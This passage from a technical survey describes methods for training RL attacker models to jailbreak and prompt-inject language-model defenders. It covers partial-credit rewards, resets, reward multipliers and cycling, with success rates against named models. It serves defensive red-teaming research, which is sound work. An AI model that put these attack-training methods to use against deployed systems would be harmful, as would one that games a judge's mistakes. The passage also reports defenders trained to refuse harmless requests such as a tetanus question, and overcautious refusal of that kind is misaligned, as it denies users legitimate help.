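1. The attacker writes prompts and the defender replies. A classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is harmful becomes the reward.
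2. The code updates the attacker and copies every prompt that scores above a threshold into a global store.
3. At fixed intervals, the defender writes a refusal to each stored prompt and fine-tunes on these refusals.
4. The code resets the attacker to its starting weights and clears its buffer of recent attempts, but keeps the global store.
5. After the last round, a final fine-tuning run uses attacks from all the rounds, so the defender's training doesn't depend on the order in which they appeared.

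Yun and colleagues used periodic hardening and resets with an attacker trained as a GFlowNet, a method that tries to produce prompts in proportion to their reward instead of repeating the best one. Against a fixed defender, however, nearly all the GFlowNet attacks they print are rewordings of one privacy question. With periodic hardening and resets, the attacks covered 6 of the classifier's 11 hazard categories, though variety levelled off after five rounds.

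Active Attacks compared its method with ordinary GFlowNet attacks by fine-tuning one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on each method's attacks, then testing each copy against the other method. Its attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on ordinary GFlowNet attacks, while ordinary GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on Active Attacks. The copy trained on ordinary GFlowNet attacks had resisted 99.8% of attacks from that same method, so testing it only on those attacks would have missed the weakness.

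The 31.28% is an average over three seeds with a standard deviation of 25.5 points, so a single run could have given a very different figure. The averages across four defenders with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters are steadier, at 28.1% and 0.2%. The repeated hardening added only 1 hour and 18 minutes, or 5.76%, to the 22 hours and 34 minutes spent training the attacker.

Yun and colleagues scored the defenders on existing attack prompts, without training a new attacker against the finished model. They checked general ability on six benchmarks and found little change, but none measures refusals of harmless requests. This matters because one of the successful "attacks" they print is an ordinary question about how doctors treat tetanus. The classifier had labelled the exchange as unsafe specialised advice, and step 3 turns such questions into examples of what to refuse. Some of the near-perfect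 resistance may therefore come from refusing harmless requests.

Hardening alone may not be enough to make an attacker change its approach. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared attackers facing a frozen defender with attackers facing a co-trained one. After 12 iterations, attack diversity retention was 0.496 with the frozen defender and 0.891 with the co-trained one, but hardening only delayed the narrowing. Even after a defender update, attacks that resembled earlier successes did 10 to 15 percentage points better than those that resembled earlier failures. An attacker that keeps its weights therefore has a reason to stay close to its old approach, and resetting the weights removes that reason.

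But a reset also removes skill. A fresh attacker can still find successes against small defenders, but against strong models it might find none to learn from. When Yin and colleagues tried an untrained 4-billion-parameter attacker on six models it had never faced, its success rate within ten attempts was zero on five of them and 0.2% on the sixth. After training on a series of targets ending with GPT-5.6-Terra, the same attacker succeeded on between 21.8% and 95.4% of cases. With a hard target, the operator could reset to a trained checkpoint saved before the attacker narrowed, though Yun and colleagues did not test this.

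### Partial credit from an easier target

Another way to help a struggling attacker is to reward it for beating an easier model. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) presents RL-Hammer, which tests each prompt injection on both a robust target and an easier one. An attack that beats both earns a reward of 1, one that beats only the robust target earns a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and one that beats only the easier target earns 1 − *w*.

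When the attacker trained only against robust models, its reward stayed near zero. Training only against Llama-3.1-8B, an easy target, produced an attacker that beat Llama every time but never beat GPT-4o. Training against both together raised the success rate against GPT-4o to 98% on 100 test cases. Training against Llama first and GPT-4o afterwards did not work, because the attacker overfitted to Llama. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues noticed that attackers partway through training against Llama sometimes found attacks that also worked on GPT-4o, then lost them. Joint training rewards these attacks as soon as they appear.

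The informative-group formula shows why this help is temporary. If no attack in a group of 8 beats the robust target and 60% of attacks beat the easy one, about 98% of groups contain different rewards. Once 99% beat the easy target, only about 8% of groups do. The attacker therefore has to find something that works on the robust target before it beats the easy one almost every time. Changing the weights can't extend that period, because GRPO's normalisation cancels the weight when attacks in a group differ only in success against the easy target. The weights matter once groups also include successes against the robust target. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on defending agents, uses RL-Hammer as a test and sets the weights at 3 to 1 in favour of the robust target.

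The easy target also has to be reasonably close to the hard one. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues added GPT-5-mini to the training targets to attack GPT-5, and reached a 72% success rate on GPT-5. An attacker trained on GPT-5-mini without GPT-5 scored 92% on GPT-5-mini and zero on GPT-5. But the attacker that reached 72% on GPT-5 managed only 29% on GPT-5-mini, so an attacker that does well on the harder model doesn't necessarily do well on the easier one. Yin and colleagues ran RL-Hammer against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra with Llama-3.1-8B as the easy target, and it never succeeded.

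Their alternative is to train against one target at a time. To choose the next target, they freeze the current attacker, try it on the candidates, and pick the most robust one it can beat at all. This test costs far less than a failed stage of training. By this standard, the attacker trained on Terra was ready for GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the family. Without any training on Sol, it succeeded in 2.9% of attempts, compared with the 1.9% that had been enough to start learning from Terra. The team couldn't afford to train it on Sol, so it is unknown how much it would have improved.

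If no suitable easier model exists, the operator can make one. *AUTO-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a copy of the target on harmful answers to weaken its safety training. An attack earns 0 if it fails on the weakened copy, 1 if it works only there, and 2 if it also works on the real target. Few attacks earn a 1 if the copy is too similar to the target, and a copy that is too weak rewards attacks unrelated to the target's own faults.

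To find the right copy, they make a series of progressively weaker copies and try the same prompts on each. A prompt that works on one copy should normally work on every weaker copy too. If it doesn't, the first weaker copy on which it fails is called the "first inverse" for that prompt. A copy's first inverse rate is the share of prompts for which it is the first inverse. A sudden jump in this rate suggests that the harmful data has damaged the model's general behaviour, so they use the last copy before the jump. This choice gave the best attacks on the six models they checked.

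Partial credit alone raised the success rate on Gemma 2 2B from 6.15% to 25.30%, but on Llama 3 8B only from 14.55% to 14.60%. The full method, which also abandons off-topic or repetitive attacks before querying the target, reached 48.15% on Gemma and 15.00% on Llama. These figures come from the 100 best strategies on the test requests, so a typical strategy succeeds less often.

AUTO-RT also includes a test closer to a repeated loop. After defences were added against the first set of strategies, a second attack on Gemma 2 2B still succeeded 47.93% of the time, compared with 3.43% for ordinary reinforcement learning. In a loop, a saved defender from an earlier round could serve as the weakened copy without extra training. It would also share many of the current defender's behaviours, which an unrelated model that is easy to attack might not.

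Partial credit can come from a second target or from comparing each attack with the best one so far, as in *Learning to Inject*. The comparison gives partial credit only if it can distinguish a near miss from an ordinary failure.

### Choosing seeds and skipping groups

Difficulty also varies between seeds, so the operator can make the attacker's task easier by choosing different seeds, without changing either model. If an attack on a seed succeeds with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. When GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected size of its update is proportional to p(1 − p), so sampling seeds in proportion to p(1 − p) puts most attempts where the attacker can learn the most. When it does divide, the signal within a large group scales with the square root of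 p(1 − p), which favours seeds of middling difficulty less strongly.

Selecting tasks by p(1 − p) could help a lot when successes cluster. The few successes that restarted learning against GPT-5.6-Terra came from about 11 of 180 tasks. The average success rate on those 11 was about 31%, enough to make most groups informative, while the other 169 tasks produced no successes. Drawing tasks uniformly puts about 94% of attempts on those 169. However, no red-teaming experiment described so far tests selection by p(1 − p), and concentrating on 11 tasks could also teach the attacker methods that work only on those tasks.

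The code has to estimate each seed's success rate p from few attempts. With s successes in n attempts, the estimate (s + 1)/(n + 2) is never zero. A seed with no successes in 8 attempts gets an estimate of 0.1, and one with none in 100 gets about 0.01. It also makes sense to draw a fixed share of seeds, perhaps a fifth, regardless of p, because a defender update can make an old seed effective again.

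These weights should apply only to the attacker's training. A seed on which every attack succeeds has a weight near zero because the attacker has nothing left to learn from it, but that seed may expose the defender's worst weakness. The defender needs a separate rule for selecting attacks to train on, based on how often it responds safely to a given attack.

A simpler measure is to skip uninformative groups. The code drops any group whose rewards are all equal and, if the budget allows, samples more until the batch is full. Dropping a group entirely also removes its KL penalty, which would otherwise pull the attacker towards the reference model. By the time the code drops a group, it has already queried the defender and the judge, which is the part that takes the most compute. Refilling needs a limit because at a success rate of 1%, the code would need about 13 groups of 8 to find one informative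 group, and at zero it would never fill the batch.

A defender can also train on a curriculum, facing easier attackers before harder ones. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026), which trains detectors against simulated influence campaigns, ranks its frozen attackers by how often they escape a set of detectors. A new detector starts with the easiest attacker and gradually faces the harder ones. The ranking uses data separate from both the training data and the final test data, which is a good precaution for any measure of difficulty.

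### Easing the contest or strengthening the attacker

The other option is to leave the contest as hard as it is and improve the attacker. PISmith does this with an exploration bonus and a multiplier on rare successes, both of which respond to the average reward r. Below a threshold τ, the multiplier is

1 + (M − 1) × (τ − r)/τ

where M is its maximum. With M = 5, a success counts five times as much when r is close to zero, three times at half the threshold, and normally once r reaches τ. The exploration bonus grows in the same way, but switches off when the attacker's output is already random enough, since too much randomness produces gibberish. This is an adaptive rule as well, acting on the attacker's learning instead of the target.

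Yin and colleagues compared the two approaches on Meta-SecAlign-8B, with the same starting attacker and training data. RL-Hammer, which makes the attacker's task easier, succeeded in 48% of attempts across 13 benchmarks, and PISmith in 87%. The gap was widest on a test of finding the right passage in a long text, at 6% and 87%. The two were almost equal on InjecAgent, at 98% and 99%. Training on three kinds of task instead of one, with 300 examples instead of 100, raised PISmith's success rate from 87% to 99%.

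Yin and colleagues combine the two approaches. They train the attacker with PISmith at every stage of a sequence of targets, and the attacker gets its first successes against the easier models. An operator who sees a few successes should try strengthening the attacker first, because every attempt still tests the real defender. If a thousand or more attempts produce no successes, switching to an easier target is the better first step.

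None of these prompt-injection experiments trained a defender, so their effect on the finished model can only be inferred. A stronger attacker should expose the defender to attacks it would otherwise face only after release, but it may leave the defender with only losses to learn from. An easier contest gives both sides a steadier training signal but can hide weaknesses.

Moderated rewards steer the attacker away from its most reliable attacks. At λ = 0.5, an attack that always works gets no reward, so the defender may rarely train on it. Seed selection can have the same effect if the defender inherits the attacker's weights. Practising on the wrong target can hide a weakness even more completely. After practising on GPT-4o-mini, Yin and colleagues' attacker was almost unable to beat GPT-5.6-Luna, and a team that had used only that attacker would have had seemingly good evidence that Luna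 was nearly safe.

### An illustrative control rule

The following rule combines some of these ideas. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no one has tested it. It keeps the current defender as the main target but sends a share w of the attacker's training groups to a defender saved from an earlier round. Every ten attacker steps, the code measures s, the success rate over all training attacks since the last check, and updates

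new w = w + (0.30 − s)

keeping w between 0 and 0.6. The goal is 30% because about 94% of groups of 8 are informative at that rate. The form follows autonomous virulence adaptation, with no memory of earlier changes and a much larger step, since a loop has only a few checks per round.

Suppose the defender hardens sharply between the first and second checks:

| Check | w | Success on current defender | Success on earlier defender | Overall success (s) | Informative groups | New w |
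|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30% | – | 30% | 94% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 4% | 45% | 4% | 28% | 26% |
| 3 | 26% | 5% | 50% | 17% | 51% | 39% |
| 4 | 39% | 12% | 60% | 31% | 77% | 38% |
| 5 | 38% | 25% | 70% | 42% | 92% | 26% |
| 6 | 26% | 30% | 75% | 42% | 93% | 14% |

At the second check, w is still zero, so the 45% comes from a separate test. The easier groups then supply most of the signal until the attacker starts to succeed against the current defender, when the rule withdraws them. The recovery in the third column is assumed, and it depends on the attacker's skills transferring from the earlier defender to the current one. The operator should test this by freezing the attacker and running it against both defenders.

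If w reaches 0.6 and success against the current defender stays at zero, the earlier defender is probably too different or too weak. The operator should switch to a defender saved between the two, or increase the attacker's exploration. If overall success stays well above 30% with w at zero, the attacker is too strong, and the defender should get more training steps. Lowering the attacker's reward would also reduce the success rate, but could hide the attacker's best attacks. To avoid losing strong attacks, the code should save any that beat the current defender in at least seven of eight replies and use them in the defender's training, whatever the curriculum does next.

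The reported attack success rate (ASR) should come only from attacks on the current defender, using a fixed set of seeds. At the third check, the ASR in the training log would be 17%, while the defender that people might use would be failing 5% of the time.

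## Balancing reward terms with multipliers and normalisation

A curriculum changes what the attacker faces, but the attacker's reward can also go out of date. The reward usually combines scores for success, diversity, faithfulness to the seed and fluency (whether prompts read like ordinary text) into one learning signal.

The simplest way to combine the reward terms is to add them with fixed weights. This failed in the earlier two-attack example, where hardening the target cut attack A's success rate from 60% to 6% and attack B's from 5% to 0.5%. B then received the higher total reward because its novelty score was 0.9 and A's was 0.2, even though A still succeeded more often. The alternatives are to multiply the terms, turn one of them into a constraint whose weight adjusts automatically, or normalise each term before adding.

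### Products and gates

If the reward is success × novelty, A earns 0.12 and B earns 0.045 before hardening. Hardening divides both rewards by ten, so A still earns 2.7 times as much as B. Multiplying the terms also gives every failed attack a reward of zero, so a group with no successes no longer pushes the attacker towards the most novel failure.

In their 2024 work on GPT-4 Turbo, Beutel and colleagues multiplied four reward terms: success, similarity to an example attack, difference from earlier attempts, and brevity. They found that multiplying them best kept the attacker from giving up on any one goal. CHASE multiplies its bypass and intent terms for a similar reason.

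The weakness of multiplying reward terms is that each term's effect depends on all the others. If the reward is success × novelty × faithfulness × brevity, a rise in novelty raises the reward by that amount times the product of the other three terms. Suppose an attack scores 0.9 for success, 0.8 for novelty and 0.9 for faithfulness, but is so long that it scores only 0.02 for brevity. Its reward is 0.013, and raising its novelty to 0.9 adds just 0.0016. If brevity were zero, improving the other terms wouldn't change the reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel a small factor that a whole group shares, unless that factor is zero.

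Beutel and colleagues thought brevity was the term most likely to fall close to zero, and it mattered least to them, so they rescaled it to run from 0.5 to 1. In the example, the brevity factor becomes 0.51, the reward becomes 0.33, and the same gain in novelty adds 0.041, about 25 times as much as before. Rescaling also weakens the limit on length. Their penalty starts at a length of 100 and reaches its maximum at 200 (the paper gives no unit). An attack of length 200 now keeps half its reward instead of less than 1%. The diversity term has no such floor, so an attack whose normalised diversity score is one unit below the batch average keeps less than 1% of its reward, even if it succeeds.

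In a product of reward terms, a term's range determines its influence, as a weight does in a sum. Multiplying the brevity term by a constant would leave the ranking of attacks unchanged, but restricting it to between 0.5 and 1 means it can at most double the reward.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach, a gate that counts an easy goal only once the model has met a harder one. For an attacker, the reward could be success × (1 + w × novelty), where success is 0 or 1. At w = 0.5, A earns 0.66 and B 0.07 before hardening, and both rewards fall tenfold after it. Beutel and colleagues' rescaled brevity term has the same form with w = 1, because 0.5 + 0.5b is half of 1 + b.

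The evidence for gates comes from mathematics, where Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to give correct answers in at most 4,000 tokens. Staying short was much easier than being correct. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Gating the length reward on correctness had a much clearer effect:

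| Training | AIME accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary reward, training lowered the model's accuracy, which was the harder goal. The gate restored accuracy but led to more long answers, and changes to the weight then had predictable effects. An attacker facing a hardened target has the same imbalance, because novelty is easier to achieve than success. However, the maths problems stayed equally difficult throughout training, whereas a target that keeps improving becomes harder to attack.

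Comparisons between sums and products are harder to interpret in red teaming. Beutel and colleagues ran curiosity-driven red teaming (CRT), an older method that adds novelty bonuses to the success reward. Its success rate averaged 69% ± 42 points over three runs, against 79% ± 13 for their full method, which also produced more varied attacks. But their method also gave the attacker its earlier attempts and trained it over several steps, so the improvement can't all be attributed to multiplying the reward terms.

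### Letting the weight adjust itself

Neither a product nor a gate lets the operator ask for a particular success rate. A constraint does. Let S be the attacker's average success, N its average novelty, and τ the lowest acceptable success rate. The problem is then

maximise N, subject to S ≥ τ

A Lagrangian multiplier, λ, moves the constraint into the objective:

L = N + λ × (S − τ), with λ ≥ 0

The attacker trains to raise L, while the code adjusts λ to lower it. When success is below τ, the bracket is negative, so a larger λ lowers L. When success is above τ, a smaller λ does. The slope of L with respect to λ is S − τ, so a downhill step of size η gives

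λ ← max(0, λ + η(τ − s))

where s is the success rate measured on the latest batch. The maximum keeps λ from going negative, which would reward failure. Because λ × τ is the same for every attack, it can't affect which attack is better, and the reward for a single attack is simply novelty + λ × success.

In the two-attack example, before hardening, A earns more than B when λ is above 0.7 / 0.55, or 1.27. After hardening, λ has to exceed 0.7 / 0.055, or 12.7. An operator who had fixed λ at 2 would have to notice the change and retune λ, but the update can find the new value automatically.

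Suppose τ is 5.5%. Before hardening, an attacker that uses B 99% of the time can meet this threshold, and λ stays at or below about 1.27. After hardening, B succeeds 0.5% of the time, so λ rises by 0.05η at each update. The attacker switches to A once λ passes 12.7, which takes about 25 updates with η = 10 and about 250 with η = 1. A succeeds 6% of the time, so λ then falls by 0.005η per update until B gives the higher reward again. In the long run the attacker uses A for ten updates out of eleven, which gives an average success rate of 5.5%.

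The example also shows why τ is hard to choose. The attacker can easily meet a threshold of 5.5% at the start, when it could succeed 60% of the time, but it could not meet a more demanding threshold, such as 30%, after hardening.

### When the threshold is out of reach

If τ is 50% and no attack succeeds more than 6% of the time, the error τ − s is at least 0.44 at every update. With η = 0.2, λ grows by at least 0.088 each time and exceeds 88 after 1,000 updates. λ grows without limit because no attacker can satisfy the constraint.

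Raising λ beyond 12.7 only shrinks the other terms' share of the reward and doesn't help the attacker choose A. At λ = 88, novelty has about 1% of the total weight, so the attacker can repeat one trick with almost no penalty. Larger λ also makes the rewards grow, which can make the updates too large. λ is then slow to come down, a problem control engineers call windup. If the operator switched to an easier target and success returned to 60%, λ would fall by only 0.02 per update and need more than 4,000 updates to get back to 1.27.

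A cap on λ stops the growth but can undo the benefit. With a cap of 10, A earns 0.2 + 10 × 0.06 = 0.80 after hardening and B earns 0.95, so the attacker chooses B again. The operator has to set the cap above the highest value the loop might need, but that value is hard to know in advance, so a multiplier that stays at its cap should trigger an alert.

Rescaling divides the whole reward by 1 + λ, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1 if each term is in that range. This prevents oversized updates without changing which attack gets a higher reward, but λ still grows and novelty still loses influence.

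If GRPO normalises the combined reward, λ cancels out of every group without a success, as the fixed weight w did earlier. The code should instead calculate separate advantages for novelty and success, then apply λ and the rescaling. In a group of failures, this shrinks the push towards novelty to 1/(1 + λ) of its normal size.

Another remedy is to tie τ to what the attacker can achieve, for example by setting it to 80% of the best recent success rate. After hardening in the example, τ would fall to 4.8%, which A can meet. However, an attacker that stops exploring would lower its own τ. To prevent this, the operator could set τ from a separate attacker trained only for success, but this would require an extra training run whenever the defender changes substantially.

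The last remedy is to make λ respond to more than the accumulated error. The plain update adds up past errors, so it reacts late and overshoots. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, standard in engineering, uses

λ = max(0, K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of past errors) + K₃ × (change in e))

where e = τ − s. The first term reacts immediately to a shortfall, and the third damps the response when the error is already shrinking. The cost is three settings to tune instead of one, and the third term amplifies noise. With 256 attacks per batch and a 6% success rate, the standard error of s is about 1.5 points, and that of the change between two batches is about 2.1. Averaging s over several batches reduces the noise but delays the response. None of this makes an impossible threshold reachable, so the sum of past errors still needs a limit.

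### What experiments with multipliers found

In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested putting a multiplier on a red-teaming attacker's success. The attacker was a small GPT-2 model, and the target was a frozen copy of the same model. A classifier scored how toxic each reply was. The attacker had to keep the average score above a threshold and its own prompts free of gibberish, with a separate multiplier for each constraint. Within these constraints, it earned reward mainly for novelty in wording and meaning.

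They compared it with CRT, which uses fixed weights, and tuned two of those weights to produce similar attack success rates. The ± figures are standard errors over three runs. A higher variety score means that successful attacks differed more in meaning.

| DiveR-CT threshold | DiveR-CT ASR | CRT weight on success | CRT ASR | Variety, DiveR-CT | Variety, CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48.5% ± 0.3 | 0.3 | 44.4% ± 5.5 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
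| 0.7 | 68.6% ± 0.5 | 0.4 | 69.2% ± 2.8 | 0.123 | 0.084 |
| 0.9 | 86.9% ± 0.7 | 1.0 | 86.8% ± 1.3 | 0.110 | 0.076 |

The threshold closely predicted the ASR, and the results varied less between runs. An operator can choose a threshold by deciding what success rate is acceptable, whereas finding the right fixed weight takes several trial runs.

Part of the gain in variety came from a better novelty score. CRT compares each attack with the average of all earlier ones, so repeating the previous attack lowers the score by at most 2/(t + 1) after t attacks, which is less than 0.0002 after 10,000 attacks. Zhao and colleagues compare each attack with its 16 nearest predecessors, so repetition quickly lowers the score. When they gave CRT this score and kept its success weight at 0.4, variety rose to 0.102, but the ASR fell from 69% to 48%. A weight can therefore need retuning when another reward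 term changes, even if the target stays the same.

The DiveR-CT study also trained attackers against two harder targets, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CRT's attack success rate fell sharply with its default weight, while DiveR-CT, with a threshold of 0.6, kept a higher success rate and produced more varied attacks. These runs were the study's closest test of a hardened target, but each one trained a new attacker against a fixed model.

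In the examples from those runs, many of the "successful" DiveR-CT attacks on the Llama models are requests for sarcasm or silly jokes, and the replies are harmless. The classifier also gave high toxicity scores to plain refusals of a simpler attacker's prompts. If real successes are rare, a growing multiplier increasingly pushes the attacker to find the classifier's mistakes. A constraint does at least remove the incentive to raise the score beyond the threshold. In the GPT-2 runs, a second classifier that the attacker had not trained against agreed more closely with the first when the threshold was lower.

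Zhao and colleagues use a different update from the plain one:

λ ← λ × exp(0.2 × λ × (τ − s))

Here s is the average toxicity score. The multiplier λ starts at 1 and is capped at 10, and the combined advantage is divided by one plus the sum of the multipliers. The paper's formula uses the same letter for the cap and the divisor, so anyone copying it should take the cap from the table of settings.

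Because λ also appears in the exponent, this update speeds up as λ grows. With a threshold of 0.5 and no successes, λ would rise from 1 to the cap in about 11 updates, ignoring the small momentum term. If a weak target had let λ drift down to 0.1, reaching the cap under the same conditions would take about 100 updates, which could be a problem just after a defender hardens. In the plotted run, λ reached the cap almost immediately and stayed there for about 200 steps, during which novelty had at most one eleventh of the total weight.

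Later in training, success and λ rose and fell in waves, with λ slightly behind. When success falls below the threshold, λ rises and the attacker concentrates on what works. By the time λ comes down, success has overshot the threshold. The attacker then drifts towards novelty until success falls too low again. Zhao and colleagues regard these waves as useful "mini resets" that push the attacker out of familiar topics, because their method's product is the set of attacks, not the final attacker. This is plausible for a frozen target, but they didn't compare it with a damped multiplier. In an adversarial loop, the waves could leave the defender training against weak attacks for several turns. The waves could also be mistaken for cycling on a chart of the ASR, so the operator should plot λ beside it.

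Papers differ somewhat on how carefully the update rate needs tuning. Zhao and colleagues tried rates of 0.005, 0.1 and 0.2 and found little difference in the variety of the attacks. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that the plain update depended heavily on its rate, and that a poor choice made λ oscillate severely and training unstable. *RedRFT* is a benchmark that reimplements five ways of training attackers, all on GPT-2 models. In its constrained methods, the attacker maximises toxicity and novelty, and the multiplier applies only to gibberish.

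The two findings may not conflict. Zhao and colleagues' update has a cap and a divisor, and they judged it by the final attacks, whereas Zheng and colleagues also examined the multiplier itself. The *RedRFT* runs were also short, with 50,000 attacks in about 195 batches of 256, so a multiplier that adjusts slowly would have had little time to reach the right value.

Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to update λ by minimising a cross-entropy loss:

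loss = −y × ln(λ) − (1 − y) × ln(1 − λ)

where y is 1 if the latest batch violated the constraint and 0 otherwise. The average loss is lowest when λ equals the share of batches that violated it. This made λ steadier in their tests, and it means an unreachable threshold would push λ towards 1 instead of infinity. But the formula ignores how large the violation is, and λ can't exceed 1. In the two-attack example, where λ has to exceed 1.27 or 12.7, the operator would need to multiply it by a constant and would be back to choosing a weight.

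Neither study tested a multiplier against a target that changed during training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the target on the attacks they collected, which made it safer on existing benchmarks, but they didn't retrain the attacker against it. Any claim that a multiplier can keep up with a target that hardens every few steps is still an inference from the mathematics and from separate runs on fixed targets.

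### Constraining something other than success

The success threshold can become unreachable because success depends on the defender. Novelty, fluency and faithfulness depend mainly on what the attacker writes, so hardening the defender doesn't put them out of reach. An operator could therefore maximise success and constrain the other terms, as the *RedRFT* benchmark does with gibberish. Zhao and colleagues also found that their gibberish multiplier oscillated less than their success multiplier.

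In the two-attack example, suppose the attacker has to maximise success while keeping average novelty at 0.4 or more. The best mix is 71% A and 29% B, both before and after hardening. Average success falls from 44% to 4.4%, but the attacker can still meet the novelty threshold. The multiplier on novelty only has to fall from 0.79 to 0.079. These values are the limits on w in the original weighted sum.

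This arrangement gives up control over the success rate. It also can't help an attacker that never succeeds, because once the attacker satisfied the novelty constraint, it would have nothing else to learn from. For most loops, this failure seems better than a multiplier that grows without limit, because it would be visible in the share of informative groups.

The defender's reward could use the same idea. The starting model usually answers nearly all harmless requests, so from the first step it can meet a requirement to keep answering 95% of them.

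### Normalising each term separately

Decoupled normalisation leaves the weights fixed but puts the reward terms on a common scale. GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation) normalises each reward within the group, applies any weights, adds the results, and then normalises the sum across the whole batch. This second normalisation keeps the updates from growing as the operator adds terms.

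In the invented group of four attacks below, only one gets partial help from a hardened target. Both reward terms have a weight of 1, and the last column omits the final batch step.

| Attack | Harm score | Novelty | Sum | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.30 | −0.99 | +0.56 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | +1.65 | +0.99 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.11 | −0.58 |
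| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.55 | −0.97 |

GRPO discourages attack 1, the only one that made any progress, because novelty varies much more than harm. GDPO gives attack 1 an advantage of +1.73 for harm and −1.18 for novelty, so training encourages it. Attack 2 still does best because the operator declared the two goals equally important.

If attack 1 had also scored zero for harm, all four harm scores would be equal, so their advantages would be zero. GDPO would then train the attacker on novelty alone, just as GRPO would. Because GDPO can enlarge small differences, it can also enlarge noise. If attack 1 had scored 0.001 because of a quirk in the judge, its harm advantage would still be +1.73, unless the code adds a large enough constant to the standard deviation.

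Decoupled normalisation does not remove the need to retune either. In a large group split equally between attacks A and B, GDPO favours A before hardening as long as the weight on novelty is below 0.59. Hardening lowers that limit to 0.16, a drop of just under fourfold, compared with tenfold for a plain sum. At a weight of 0.5, both methods still switch from A to B.

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and code, without an adversary. On tool use, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five runs per method, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The share of output in the correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the model produced no correctly formatted output. On mathematics, one model's accuracy reward began to fall after about 400 steps of GRPO but kept improving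 with GDPO.

AdvGRPO provides evidence from a loop in which the defender also changes. In the ablation described earlier, Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced GDPO with a weighted sum and got weaker defenders on average, but the runs varied too much to establish the size of the effect. Any benefit from GDPO probably came through the attacker, because the attacker's reward combines the harm it draws out with the quality of its prompts. Each group of defender replies has only one reward, either for safety or for helpfulness, so normalising rewards separately makes no difference within the group.

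Bullwinkel and colleagues also multiply and gate scores within individual reward terms. Their judge multiplies scores for several criteria, so a reply must be on topic to score highly. The code sets the prompt-quality score to zero if the attacker's output has the headings or numbered lists typical of an answer, a sign that the attacker is answering the harmful request itself instead of writing an attack.

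Gating novelty on success and then normalising each term separately makes the degree of novelty matter only when a group contains at least two successes, a side effect that an operator might welcome. In a group of 8 with one success, the other seven attacks score zero on both terms. The successful attack then gets an advantage of +2.6 for success and another +2.6 for novelty, whether its novelty score is 0.2 or 0.9.

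## Training against past opponents to prevent cycling

In most loops, each model trains only against the latest version of the other. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues, for example, bring back earlier attackers, so the defender could stop guarding against an old attack without losing any reward.

### How a loop goes round in circles

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, illustrate cycling with two attack patterns, A and B. The defender learns to resist A but forgets how to resist B. The attacker then returns to B, and the defender has to relearn that defence. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), a study of two-player games, notes a case of such forgetting, in which a player hardened against an adversary then did worse against its original opponent.

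Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example of cycling. If each new player trains only to beat the previous one, paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. Every new player wins all its training games, but the fourth player is the same as the first.

In rock-paper-scissors, no move beats both rock and paper, but in red teaming a defender can learn to resist attacks A and B at once. If the cycle comes from forgetting, training on both attacks can end it.

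Cycling is harder to prevent when it comes from a trade-off. Suppose a defender can't tell harmful requests framed as stories from harmless ones. If it answers them all, the attacker hides harmful requests in stories. When the defender responds by refusing them all, the attacker switches to rewriting harmless requests as stories and earns reward for the wrongful refusals, as both Wen's and Liu's loops allow. Training against past opponents can penalize both mistakes, but the cycle ends only when the defender learns to distinguish the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

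### A two-number model of the cycle

Let x be how strongly the defender leans towards refusing stories, and y how strongly the attacker leans towards putting harmful requests in them instead of harmless ones. The defender's gain is f = xy, and the attacker loses the same amount. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both sides take a gradient step of size η at the same time,

new x = x + ηy

new y = y − ηx

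When we square both lines and add them, the cross terms cancel, leaving (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step. With η = 0.1 the factor is about 1.005, which compounds to 1.64 after 100 steps. The two sides spiral outwards even though each is improving its own position as well as it can.

Now add a pull of strength k towards the equilibrium:

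new x = x + η(y − kx)

new y = y + η(−x − ky)

The factor becomes √((1 − ηk)² + η²). With η and k both 0.1, it is about 0.995, and the distance shrinks to 0.61 of its starting value after 100 steps. For the distance to shrink, the pull k must be greater than about half the step size η, or 0.05 here, so a larger step size needs a stronger pull.

The KL penalty exerts a similar pull towards the reference model, but the reference model is unlikely to be at the equilibrium. If the pull in the toy game is towards some other fixed point, the two sides settle at about a tenth of that point's distance from the equilibrium. A stronger pull would leave them further away. *DeepSeekMath*'s iterative variant replaces the reference with the current model, but if this happened at every step, the pull would always be zero and the spiral would return.

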